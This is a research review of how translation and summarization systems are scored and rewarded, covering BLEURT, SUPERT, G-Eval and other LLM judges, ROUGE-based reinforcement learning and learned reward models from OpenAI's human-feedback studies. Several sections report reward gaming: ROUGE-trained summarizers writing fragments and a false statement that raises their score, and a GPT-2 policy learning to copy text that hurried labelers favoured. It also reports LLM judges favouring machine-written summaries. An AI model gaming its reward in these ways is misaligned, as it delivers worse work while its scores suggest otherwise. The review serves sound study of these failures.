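Shu and colleagues call this a contrastive-margin loss. Suppose BLEURT gives the best candidate 0.6 and the worst 0.1, and α is 0.1. The required margin *m* is then 0.05. If the model currently scores the best candidate −1.00 and the worst −0.98, the loss is 0.07, and training raises the best candidate's score relative to the worst's until it leads by 0.05. An older loss lowers whichever competing candidate the model ranks highest, but that candidate may be nearly as good as the best one, and lowering it can leave a worse one ranked above it. Training on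 BLEURT with the older loss was unstable. The contrastive-margin loss lowers the worst candidate instead, which is safer. It also needs the model's scores for only two candidates, which saves memory when both the translator and the metric are large networks.

They trained models to translate from four languages into English, starting each from an ordinary supervised baseline. For the BLEU reward, they used a smoothed version of the metric that works on single sentences.

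| Source language | BLEU: baseline | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on BLEURT | BLEURT: baseline | BLEURT: trained on BLEU | BLEURT: trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

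Training on BLEU raised BLEU by less than one point for every language. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by more than 10% for all four languages, and by 80% for Russian, but lowered BLEU for three of them, most of all for Japanese. The percentages overstate the gains because zero on BLEURT's scale has no special meaning. The standard deviation of BLEURT scores across the baseline models' translations was 0.48, which makes the Russian gain about a seventh of a standard deviation and the Romanian gain about a sixtieth.

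BLEU's gains are small partly because it often can't distinguish between the candidates. The ten candidates usually differ by only a few words, and if none of those words matches the reference, all ten get the same score. The model then learns very little from that sentence. BLEURT nearly always gives the candidates different scores, though the differences may not be correct.

Shu and colleagues then had crowd workers compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese. For each language, they drew 50 sentences for each of four comparisons and had three workers judge each one, for a total of 1,800 judgments. One comparison, between the reference and the baseline, was a check on the workers. Workers rated adequacy (whether the translation means the same thing), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). They relied mostly on the reference, since few could be expected to know the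 source language. The table combines the three languages and shows the percentage of sentences on which the majority preferred the first model, then the second. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BLEURT vs baseline | 24–22 | 21–21 | 23–17 |
| Trained on BLEU vs baseline | 26–16 | 21–17 | 22–16 |
| Trained on BLEURT vs trained on BLEU | 27–23 | 23–23 | 25–22 |

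The paper concludes that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage. The results are in that direction, but the differences are small. Each comparison covers at most 150 sentences, so 24% against 22% means about 36 sentences against 33. None of the nine differences is significant at the 5% level by a sign test. The largest, in adequacy, favours the model trained on BLEU over the baseline.

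The Japanese result is more informative about BLEU. The BLEU score fell by eight points, which would normally suggest a much worse translator, but the workers found the new translations about as good as the old ones. They slightly preferred the baseline on adequacy and the new model on fluency and coverage.

The researchers also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than the baseline's, 10 about the same and 5 worse. The reference for one of the better ones mentions "recent" scientific achievements, and the model wrote "the latest" breakthroughs where the baseline had "modern" ones. They also found a flaw in BLEURT that training could exploit. In a constructed example about a basketball player, replacing one wrong surname with another changed the score considerably, even though the rest of the text stayed the same. Rare words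 seem to affect BLEURT scores unpredictably, and news summaries contain many names.

### Scores that need no reference

*SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) scores summaries of groups of news articles without human-written references or human ratings. It takes the first 10 to 15 sentences of each article as a makeshift reference and compares the summary with them using word vectors, much as BERTScore would. Several more complex ways of picking important sentences did no better, because news writers put the main points at the top.

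In the TAC data from 2008 and 2009, assessors scored each summary by how much of the content of four human summaries it contained. Within a topic, SUPERT's τ with these scores was 0.33 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2009, compared with 0.24 and 0.28 for an older method that compares word frequencies in the summary and its sources. ROUGE-1 with the four human references reached 0.50 and 0.53. A good set of references therefore helped much more than better word vectors, at least for judging content.

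The same test included the reward model of Böhm and colleagues, trained on 2,500 ratings of single-article summaries from CNN/DailyMail. Its τ was 0.00 in one year and 0.03 in the other. The test differed from the model's training task in that each summary covered ten articles and the assessors judged only content. Even so, the near-zero correlations show that a score trained on 2,500 ratings may be of little use on other kinds of text.

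Gao and colleagues also used SUPERT as a reward for an extractive summarizer. On the 2008 data, the summarizer reached a ROUGE-1 score of 37.6, compared with 35.3 when the reward was the word-frequency method. They left human evaluation for later work, so the experiment shows that optimizing SUPERT also raises ROUGE, but not whether readers would notice the difference.

### Language models as judges

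By 2023, large language models could follow written grading instructions, so researchers could ask them for ratings without training a metric. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first careful versions of this approach. Its prompt explains the task and defines one quality, such as coherence, and the model writes the evaluation steps. The model then receives the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a score from 1 to 5.

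Models nearly always answer with a whole number, often the same one, which leaves many summaries tied. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score by its probability:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}p(i)\cdot i$$

GPT-4 did not report these probabilities, so the researchers asked it for each score 20 times and averaged the answers. If it answered 4 seven times, 3 twelve times and 2 once, the summary's score would be 3.3. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) states the more general point in its title.

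The table gives summary-level Spearman correlations with the SummEval experts' ratings. UniEval is a smaller model that rates a summary by answering a question about each quality.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
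| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

BERTScore's large advantage over BLEU on translations has almost disappeared here. The big improvement comes with metrics that take the article as input. G-Eval with GPT-4 has an average τ of 0.42, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE-1. If there are no ties, this means G-Eval orders about 71% of pairs as the experts do, and ROUGE-1 about 58%. The prompting method matters much less than the model. Leaving out the self-written evaluation steps lowered GPT-4's average Spearman correlation only from 0.51 to 0.50, whereas GPT-3.5 with the full method scored below the much smaller UniEval.

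Liu and colleagues also tested the metrics against human judgments of factual consistency for two sets of summaries. ROUGE-2's correlation was 0.42 on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries copy a lot, and 0.08 on XSum, where models write their own sentences. This drop is consistent with ROUGE mostly detecting copying, but XSum's unreliable references could also explain it. GPT-4's correlations on the same sets were 0.69 and 0.54.

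G-Eval favored summaries written by a language model, which would be a serious failing in a reward. The researchers used it to score pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that people had already compared. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even when people had preferred the freelancer's. The differences were at most a quarter of a point, and people barely agreed with one another on these pairs. But the researchers warn that if such scores served as rewards, language models could end up reinforcing their own habits.

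### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Prompting a large model is convenient, but a small model trained to predict human ratings can still compete with it. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics researchers and reward-model researchers do much the same work but rarely cite each other, and supports this with two experiments.

The first uses SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave language models the same instructions as the human raters and had them answer yes or no to whether the source article supports what the summary reports, for 7,793 summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among them, with a correlation of 0.50 with the human answers, and GPT-5 had 0.47. The SEAHORSE researchers had trained a version of mT5, a much older and smaller model, on the ratings they collected,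 and it reached 0.59. ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.13.

Some of the trained model's lead may be an artefact of the comparison. The model produces a graded score, while the judges could only answer yes or no. Splitting a normally distributed score into two halves lowers its correlation by about a fifth, which would reduce the trained model's correlation from 0.59 to 0.47. The model had also learned from the same pool of raters, including any odd habits they had.

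The human answers limit how well any judge can score here. Two raters agreed on 73% of summaries, and Gemini agreed with the human answer on 73.9%, so it predicted one rater's answer about as well as another rater would. By the calculation in the last section, a perfect judge would reach between 73% and 84%. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other 89% of the time, which suggests that they applied a shared standard slightly different from the raters'. Newer models have replaced both, but a more capable judge might not score much higher on such noisy labels.

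In the second experiment, Gehrmann took hard pairs of translations from a test for reward models and counted how often each model picked the translation that people had rated higher. CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, reads the source and the translation but no reference.

| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
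| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi was the best at judging Chinese output and about level with the best on German, but it did worst on both kinds of English output. The round percentages suggest around 100 pairs per column, so gaps of a few points could be chance. GPT-4o and Aya Expanse also date from 2024. Still, the test's developers had taken the large models' difficulties as a sign that reward models needed more sophisticated methods, without trying an existing translation metric.

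### Judges of summaries in 2026

Researchers now check language-model judges for the kinds of faults that earlier researchers looked for in human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) has 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries. It fits a statistical model from educational testing that separates the quality of a summary from the severity of the rater and from how each rater uses the five-point scale. Correlations can't reveal differences in severity because they ignore constant offsets. Such differences wouldn't matter when ranking summaries with a single judge, but they would when comparing scores from different judges.

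On some long texts, language-model judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which covers machine-written surveys of scientific literature, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 between the judge and people and 0.70 between people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge replaced one person on the panel, overall agreement barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.64, while random answers in that place lowered it to 0.25. Repeated runs of the judge also gave nearly identical scores, which shows that it is consistent but not that it is unbiased.

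G-Eval's developers worried that language-model judges prefer machine-written summaries, but in at least one recent comparison that preference was weaker, or perhaps limited to certain qualities. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had both people and language-model judges compare human summaries with those of five models, and took steps to reduce the judges' biases. In one set of comparisons, people preferred the human summary to each model's 70 to 95% of the time. The judges also rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness. Their scores for coherence and conciseness shifted partly in favour of the models, and the gap in people's ratings also narrowed on some of the data. A judge asked only how well a summary reads could therefore favour the less informative one.

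## Experiments that swapped ROUGE for a learned reward, 2017 to 2019

Correlation studies measure how well a score ranks existing summaries, but testing the score as a reward requires training a summarizer on it and having people judge the output. Several teams did this between 2017 and 2019, mostly on CNN/DailyMail, and people usually preferred the systems trained on something other than ROUGE alone. But most of the experiments changed more than the reward. Only one compared the same system trained on ROUGE and trained on a score learned entirely from human ratings, and that test covered 20 articles.

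### Training on ROUGE alone

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), at Salesforce, trained a neural summarizer in three ways in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. The first version had only supervised training, also called likelihood training. The other two started from the first and were trained further, one with ROUGE-L as its only reward and the other with a mixture of the likelihood and ROUGE-L objectives.

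In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes two summaries of each article. It samples each word of one from its predicted probabilities, and always picks the most probable word for the other. Training makes the sampled summary's words more likely if its ROUGE-L score is higher, in proportion to its lead, and less likely if its score is lower.

Crowd workers then rated the summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance (how well a summary captured the important parts of the article). Five people rated each summary. The ROUGE scores cover the whole test set.

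| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst ratings. Its most common fault was ending summaries with a string of short, broken-off sentences. One summary, about a Formula 1 race that Jenson Button could not start, opens with two good sentences copied from the article but continues with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends with the single words "In" and "And". It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, higher than the likelihood model's summary of the same article (41.6) and the mixed model's (44.0).

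The broken part of that summary also contains a false statement that raises its ROUGE score. According to the reference, Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race. The summary names Button instead of Hamilton, but "has out-qualified", "finished ahead of" and "Nico Rosberg at" all match the reference, in the same order.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

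A little likelihood training in the mixture was enough to prevent this. The ROUGE-L term had a weight of 0.9984 and the likelihood term 0.0016, a ratio of about 600 to 1. The effective ratio is smaller because the ROUGE-L term is also multiplied by the difference between the two summaries' scores. If they are 5 points apart, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ratio is about 30 to 1. Likelihood training also pushes consistently towards ordinary English, while the pushes from randomly drawn summaries partly cancel out.

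The mixed model scored about 0.3 points higher than the likelihood model on both ratings. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) used a similar evaluation, with five people rating 100 summaries, and reported 95% margins of error of just under 0.2 points on each average. With margins of that size, the mixed model's lead is probably real but small, while the loss of 2.6 readability points from training on ROUGE-L alone is far too large to be chance.

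### Where ROUGE rewards did less harm

A ROUGE reward can damage the writing only if the policy chooses the words. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an extractive system called Refresh, using the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as the reward. Refresh can only pick whole sentences from the article, so it can't produce fragments. It did better than the competing systems in two human evaluations. In one, people said which system's summaries they preferred, and in the other, they tried to answer questions about an article from its summary.

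Refresh also shows why a reward for the whole summary can be useful. Earlier extractive systems learned from labels that marked each sentence as belonging in the summary or not. But articles usually have many good extracts. For one CNN story about a mosquito-borne virus, Narayan and colleagues list 16 combinations of sentences with an average ROUGE score of at least 50. Training on only the best combination treats the other 15 as wrong. If a system instead scores each sentence separately, it may choose several that repeat one another.

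Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, limited the damage from reinforcement learning in an abstractive system by applying it to only one of two networks. The extractor picks sentences from the article, and the abstractor rewrites each of them more briefly. The abstractor learns by likelihood training and then stays fixed. Reinforcement learning trains the extractor, which gets a high reward when the rewritten sentence matches the reference well. This reward raised ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 40.0.

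They compared their final system, which also removed repeated phrases, with the model of See and colleagues on 100 articles, using three judges for each. The judges preferred the new system's summary for readability 133 times and the older one's 128 times, with 39 ties. For relevance, they preferred the new system's 137 times and the older one's 120 times. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the results showed no sign of the collapse that Paulus and colleagues had seen.

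### Rewards built from questions, new phrases and word meanings

Before anyone trained a summary reward model on human ratings, some researchers designed replacements for ROUGE by hand. Kryściński and colleagues started from the observation that models copy too much from the article. In the reference summaries, 72% of three-word sequences do not appear in the article. The figure was 25% for their likelihood-trained model, and adding a ROUGE-L reward lowered it to 24%. In a version with an extra language model to help generate the text, the ROUGE-L reward lowered it from 26% to 20%, presumably because copying is a safe way to match the reference summaries.

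They therefore gave the policy a second reward for three-word sequences that do not appear in the article, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for ROUGE-L. The share of new sequences rose to 37%, but readers did not like the summaries any better, even though good human summaries contain new phrases. Readers rated the new system 6.35 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the model of See and colleagues, which copies nearly everything, and found the two about equally relevant.

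Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used a reward based on answering questions. Their program blanks out a name in a sentence from the article, and a separate question-answering model tries to fill it in after reading only the summary. If the blank is the name of the driver who missed a 100th race in the Formula 1 story, a summary that never mentions Button would fail. The program measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones and how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. Neither measure needs a reference summary.

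They tested these measures on the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The probability measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, while ROUGE-L had 0.13 and 0.18. They then used part of the ratings to fit a weighted sum that predicts readability and relevance together:

$$\text{reward}=0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L}+2.27\,\text{answer probability}+0.64\,\text{answer overlap}$$

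The reward is learned from people only in a limited sense, because human ratings determine three weights. ROUGE-L is still a component of the reward because the best-performing combination included it.

Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10. All the systems started from the same likelihood-trained model.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
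| None | 42.2 | 37.4 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.6 | 41.6 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Question answering and ROUGE-L, equal weights | 43.4 | 38.3 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| The same, with learned weights | 42.7 | 37.9 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Learned weights, with extra training on the test articles | 42.7 | 38.0 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human reference summaries | | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The ROUGE-L reward again raised ROUGE but made the summaries much less readable. They tended to start reasonably and turn into nonsense as they got longer. The learned weighting improved relevance over the starting model, with no significant loss of readability. Training on the test articles without their reference summaries improved relevance further, and was possible because the question-answering measures don't need reference summaries. Equal weights raised ROUGE-L's share of the total weight from under a quarter to a third, and readability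 was a point lower.

The comparison between the ROUGE-L and question-answering rewards is less convincing than it looks in the table, because the amount of likelihood training also differed. The question-answering runs weighted the reward and the likelihood term equally, at 0.5 each, while the ROUGE-L run apparently kept the reward weight of 0.9984 used by Paulus and colleagues. By Scialom and colleagues' own formula, likelihood had about 600 times as much weight relative to the reward in the question-answering runs as in the ROUGE-L run, and it may account for much of the readability of the summaries. They instead took the lower reward weight to mean that their reward did not need likelihood training to keep the summaries readable. It is also unclear why the ROUGE-L run was so much worse than the earlier mixture if both used the same weights.

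BERTScore compares a summary with the reference, as ROUGE does, but matches words by meaning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) trained one model on BERTScore alone and another on the mixture of ROUGE-L and likelihood. Judges compared the two models' summaries on 500 items from each of two datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, they found the BERTScore model's summary more relevant in 49% of cases and the ROUGE model's in 39%. They found the BERTScore model's summary more fluent in 54% of cases and the ROUGE model's in 32%. The BERTScore model had the lower ROUGE-L score, 31.0 against 33.1.

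Repetition explains at least part of this result. In the ROUGE model's summaries, 67% of five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 22% for the BERTScore model. Paulus and colleagues had prevented most repetition with a rule that stops the finished model from repeating any three-word sequence. Li and colleagues left this rule out to see what training alone would produce. That is a fair way to study rewards, but anyone using the ROUGE model in practice would have applied the rule, which might have made the gap much smaller.

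BERTScore is not trained on human ratings of summaries, yet people preferred the model trained with BERTScore as its reward to the one trained with ROUGE. So when a system trained on human ratings beats one trained on ROUGE, some of the improvement may come from no longer using ROUGE.

### A reward model from 2,500 ratings

Böhm and colleagues trained a network to predict human ratings of summaries. The ratings came from a study by Chaganty and colleagues on the cost of human evaluation. They covered five summaries of each of 500 articles: the reference summary, two from models by See and colleagues, and two from the likelihood-only and mixed models of Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers scored the overall quality of each summary as −1, 0 or 1, and the network learned to predict the average score.

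The reward model uses BERT to turn the article into one vector and the summary into another. BERT can read only 512 tokens, so longer texts go through it in overlapping windows. A small network with one hidden layer takes both vectors and outputs a single number. Training changes only this small network, because 2,500 ratings are too few to adjust BERT safely. The researchers tried both losses described earlier, regression on the ratings and preference between pairs of summaries.

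They tested each version on summaries held out from training. Besides correlations, they measured how well a score identifies good summaries, defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that are also among the best two of the five. Precision is the share of summaries classified as good that really are good, and recall is the share of good summaries that are classified as good.

| Score | Spearman correlation | Precision | Recall |
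|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| Similarity of BERT vectors for summary and reference | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Trained on preferences, without BERT | 0.318 | 0.481 | 0.524 |
| Trained by regression, with BERT | 0.487 | 0.544 | 0.597 |
| Trained on preferences, with BERT | 0.505 | 0.556 | 0.608 |

ROUGE's precision is even worse than it looks, because picking summaries at random could be right up to 40% of the time. Unless ratings tie, at most two of an article's five summaries can be good. Summaries with the highest possible rating also had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as summaries people liked less.

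In the third and fourth rows, BERT vectors without any ratings and a network trained on the ratings with a simpler text encoder both did little better than ROUGE. The best model, which combined BERT with the ratings, reached 0.505. The comparison isn't exact, because the third row uses the reference and the models trained on ratings use the article. But it suggests that 2,500 ratings are enough only if the network has already learned a good deal about language. Whether the network was trained by regression or on preferences mattered much less.

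The make-up of the data may have helped or hurt ROUGE. One of the five summaries is the reference itself, which gets a perfect ROUGE score of 1 because it is compared with itself. If the correlations include the reference, they partly depend on how much the raters liked it.

The best model's precision of 0.556 also means that nearly half of the summaries it marks as good are not. But Böhm and colleagues wanted a reward for one task, not a general evaluation metric. The near-zero correlations that Gao and colleagues later found on summaries of groups of articles are therefore weak evidence about whether the model can guide a summarizer on single CNN/DailyMail articles.

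### Two human tests of the learned reward

In the first test, Böhm and colleagues compared NeuralTD, an extractive system they had trained with their reward, with two other extractive systems, Refresh and Chen and Bansal's extractor without its rewriting step. Five people rated the overall quality of summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3, and were told to consider how informative and concise the summaries were.

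| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Rated best (including ties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70% |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33% |
| Chen and Bansal's extractor | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 7% |

The three systems' ratings are in the reverse order of their ROUGE-1 scores, and all the differences are statistically significant. Length probably explains the ROUGE scores. The lowest-rated system wrote 95 tokens on average and the other two 83 and 86, and ROUGE F₁ tends to rise with length in this range. Redundancy explains little of the lowest-rated system's low rating. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences and received an average rating of only 1.2, but without them the system's average would still be at most about 1.73.

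This test can't show how much of NeuralTD's lead came from the reward, because the systems also differ in design and training. Refresh and the other extractor learn one policy from the training articles and apply it to new ones. NeuralTD trains a new policy for every article it summarizes, trying combinations of sentences and looking up their rewards. It can do this because the learned reward needs no reference summary, but each summary takes far more computation.

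The researchers also gave NeuralTD an advantage by adding 0.5 to its reward for each of the article's first three sentences that it picked. They chose 0.5 after reading summaries produced with several different bonuses. Raters tend to like the opening sentences even better than the human-written highlights, so this kind of bonus would probably improve results with any reward. The test didn't include NeuralTD without the bonus, or the first three sentences alone, for comparison.

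The second test was much better controlled. Böhm and colleagues took Chen and Bansal's full system, including its rewriting step, and trained the extractor once with the original ROUGE rewards and once with their learned reward, keeping the abstractor the same. Three people rated both summaries of each of 20 articles, this time also considering grammar and whether the summary was true to the article.

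| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Higher-rated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The networks and the articles were the same, so differences in design can't explain the result. The judges were different people from the crowd workers whose ratings had trained the reward, so the reward had learned something that other people cared about too.

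The percentages come from 20 articles, on which the learned reward had 15 wins, 3 losses and 2 ties. A sign test gives a *p*-value of about 0.008, so it is fairly certain that the learned reward did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Excluding ties, the 95% confidence interval for its share of wins is about 59% to 96%. Each reward also appears to have had only one training run, and reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different models from one run to the next.

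Böhm and colleagues made the system trained on the learned reward stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, because the original system's summaries were about that long. This cap makes the comparison fairer, since raters tend to prefer longer summaries, but it leaves open whether the learned reward would have produced summaries of a sensible length without it. The system also still depended on reference summaries, both to set the cap and to train the abstractor.

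The two versions also assigned rewards differently. The original used ROUGE-L to compare each chosen sentence with the reference sentence in the same position, and considered the summary as a whole only in the final reward. The new version scored the draft with and without each added sentence and rewarded the difference, so a sentence that repeated earlier information got credit only for what it added. In the original, such a sentence could still match its reference sentence. Six summaries from the ROUGE version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the new version. Some of that improvement might have appeared if ROUGE had scored whole drafts in the same way.

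Neither reward could correct the abstractor's mistakes. In one article, Manny Pacquiao promises to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout, but the summary attributes the promise to Mayweather. Raters scored these rewritten summaries lower overall than the extractive ones in the first test, and the researchers partly blamed such errors. A reward that controlled the wording might prevent them, but it could also damage the writing in more ways.

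### Sixty thousand comparisons and a model that copies

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used a learned reward to control every word, and trained it on far more human judgments. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labelers at Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of each text. The researchers collected 60,000 such choices for CNN/DailyMail and 60,000 for Reddit posts. The reward included a penalty on KL divergence.

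The researchers gathered most of the labelers' choices while the policy was training. A reward model trained only on ratings of the original model's summaries may score new summaries inaccurately once the policy has changed a lot, so the labelers kept rating new ones and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. On both datasets, labelers preferred the policy trained with the regularly updated reward model about 65% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original summaries.

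The main comparison was with supervised training on the reference summaries, and no model was trained on ROUGE. For each pair of systems, three labelers judged summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority vote decided which summary was better. The table shows how often the majority preferred the policy trained only on human feedback.

| Compared with | Reddit | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
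| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model with human feedback added | 80% | 74% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

ROUGE ranks the models differently. The policy trained only on human feedback scored below the supervised model on both datasets, and the one trained with both supervision and human feedback scored highest of the trained models. Ziegler and colleagues were more worried by the fourth row, where a summarizer beat human writers 96% of the time, a rate too high for them to believe.

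The policy had learned to copy. The next table shows the share of its sentences that appear word for word in the source text. It also gives the results of an accuracy check, in which the researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only supported statements.

| Model | ROUGE-1, Reddit | Copied, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | Copied, CNN/DailyMail | Accurate, CNN/DailyMail |
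|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 15.9 | 4% | 6 of 30 | 28.4 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 17.5 | 3% | 8 of 30 | 39.5 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 16.8 | 71% | 26 of 30 | 37.4 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 18.4 | 6% | 11 of 30 | 40.1 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

The policy copied selectively. On Reddit, it began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or something similar. On CNN/DailyMail, the rate fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article began with a short label and a colon. The researchers called their models "smart copiers", but they noted that the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward model.

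One reason for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down summaries for including information that was not in the text and, for CNN/DailyMail, for inexact quotations, but did not mention copying. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied, and those summaries were accurate. Labelers picked them, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy produced more of them. On this account, the labelers were right to prefer the copies. The supervised model paraphrased badly, swapping names and running separate sentences together. On Reddit, only 8 of its 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 26 for a policy that scored lower on ROUGE-1.

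OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labelers also preferred copied sentences to the human-written references, even though the team judged the references to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The team concluded that labelers in a hurry had followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking whether a sentence occurs in the text is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true. On a sample of Reddit posts, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while two labelers did so 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

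Collecting choices during training made this hard to catch. Labelers had to return each answer within about 30 minutes, and by the time Scale AI identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model. The final evaluation couldn't reveal the problem either, because the judges came from the same pool and would favor the results of a reward model that had learned their shortcut.

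Starting from the supervised model largely prevented the copying, probably because the KL penalty kept the policy close to a model that seldom copied. The resulting model scored higher on ROUGE and wrote more of its own sentences, but it was accurate less often and labelers liked it less. None of the trained models was both accurate and good at paraphrasing.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data more than the method. They planned to collect human choices in large batches between rounds of training, which would leave time to check the labelers' work. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, a group that included many of the same researchers, tried again and also optimized ROUGE for comparison. People preferred the summaries optimized for the learned reward.

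## Reward model and ROUGE as predictors of human choices in OpenAI's 2020 study

In their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues trained models and selected summaries to raise a score. They also measured how well different scores predict which of two summaries a person will choose. They tested ROUGE and a learned reward on the same kind of human judgments, including choices between two summaries of the same text by the same model, which is the comparison that matters in training.

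### The comparisons behind the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer affected the result, so they trained each model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the version that did best on a development set.

The pairs came from whichever summarizers the team had at the time. About 44% of them contained a model's summary and the poster's own TL;DR, and about 41% contained two summaries from the same model, according to the paper's list of sources. Later batches included summaries from 1.3-billion-parameter policies trained on earlier reward models. No summaries came from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, because the team trained it on the finished reward model.

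The researchers also trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to see what limits accuracy. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the gain from doubling the data stayed the same, raising accuracy by five more points with data alone would take about 1.5 million comparisons, or about 23 times as many. Labelers had already spent thousands of hours on the existing comparisons.

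### Two summaries from one model

If labelers usually prefer model A's summaries to model B's, a metric that gives higher scores to some habit of model A's will often match their choices, even if it doesn't separate A's good summaries from its bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues removed this advantage by drawing both summaries in a pair from the same model with the same sampling settings. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at a temperature of 0 the two summaries would have been identical. The study used 0.7 for Reddit and 0.3 for news.

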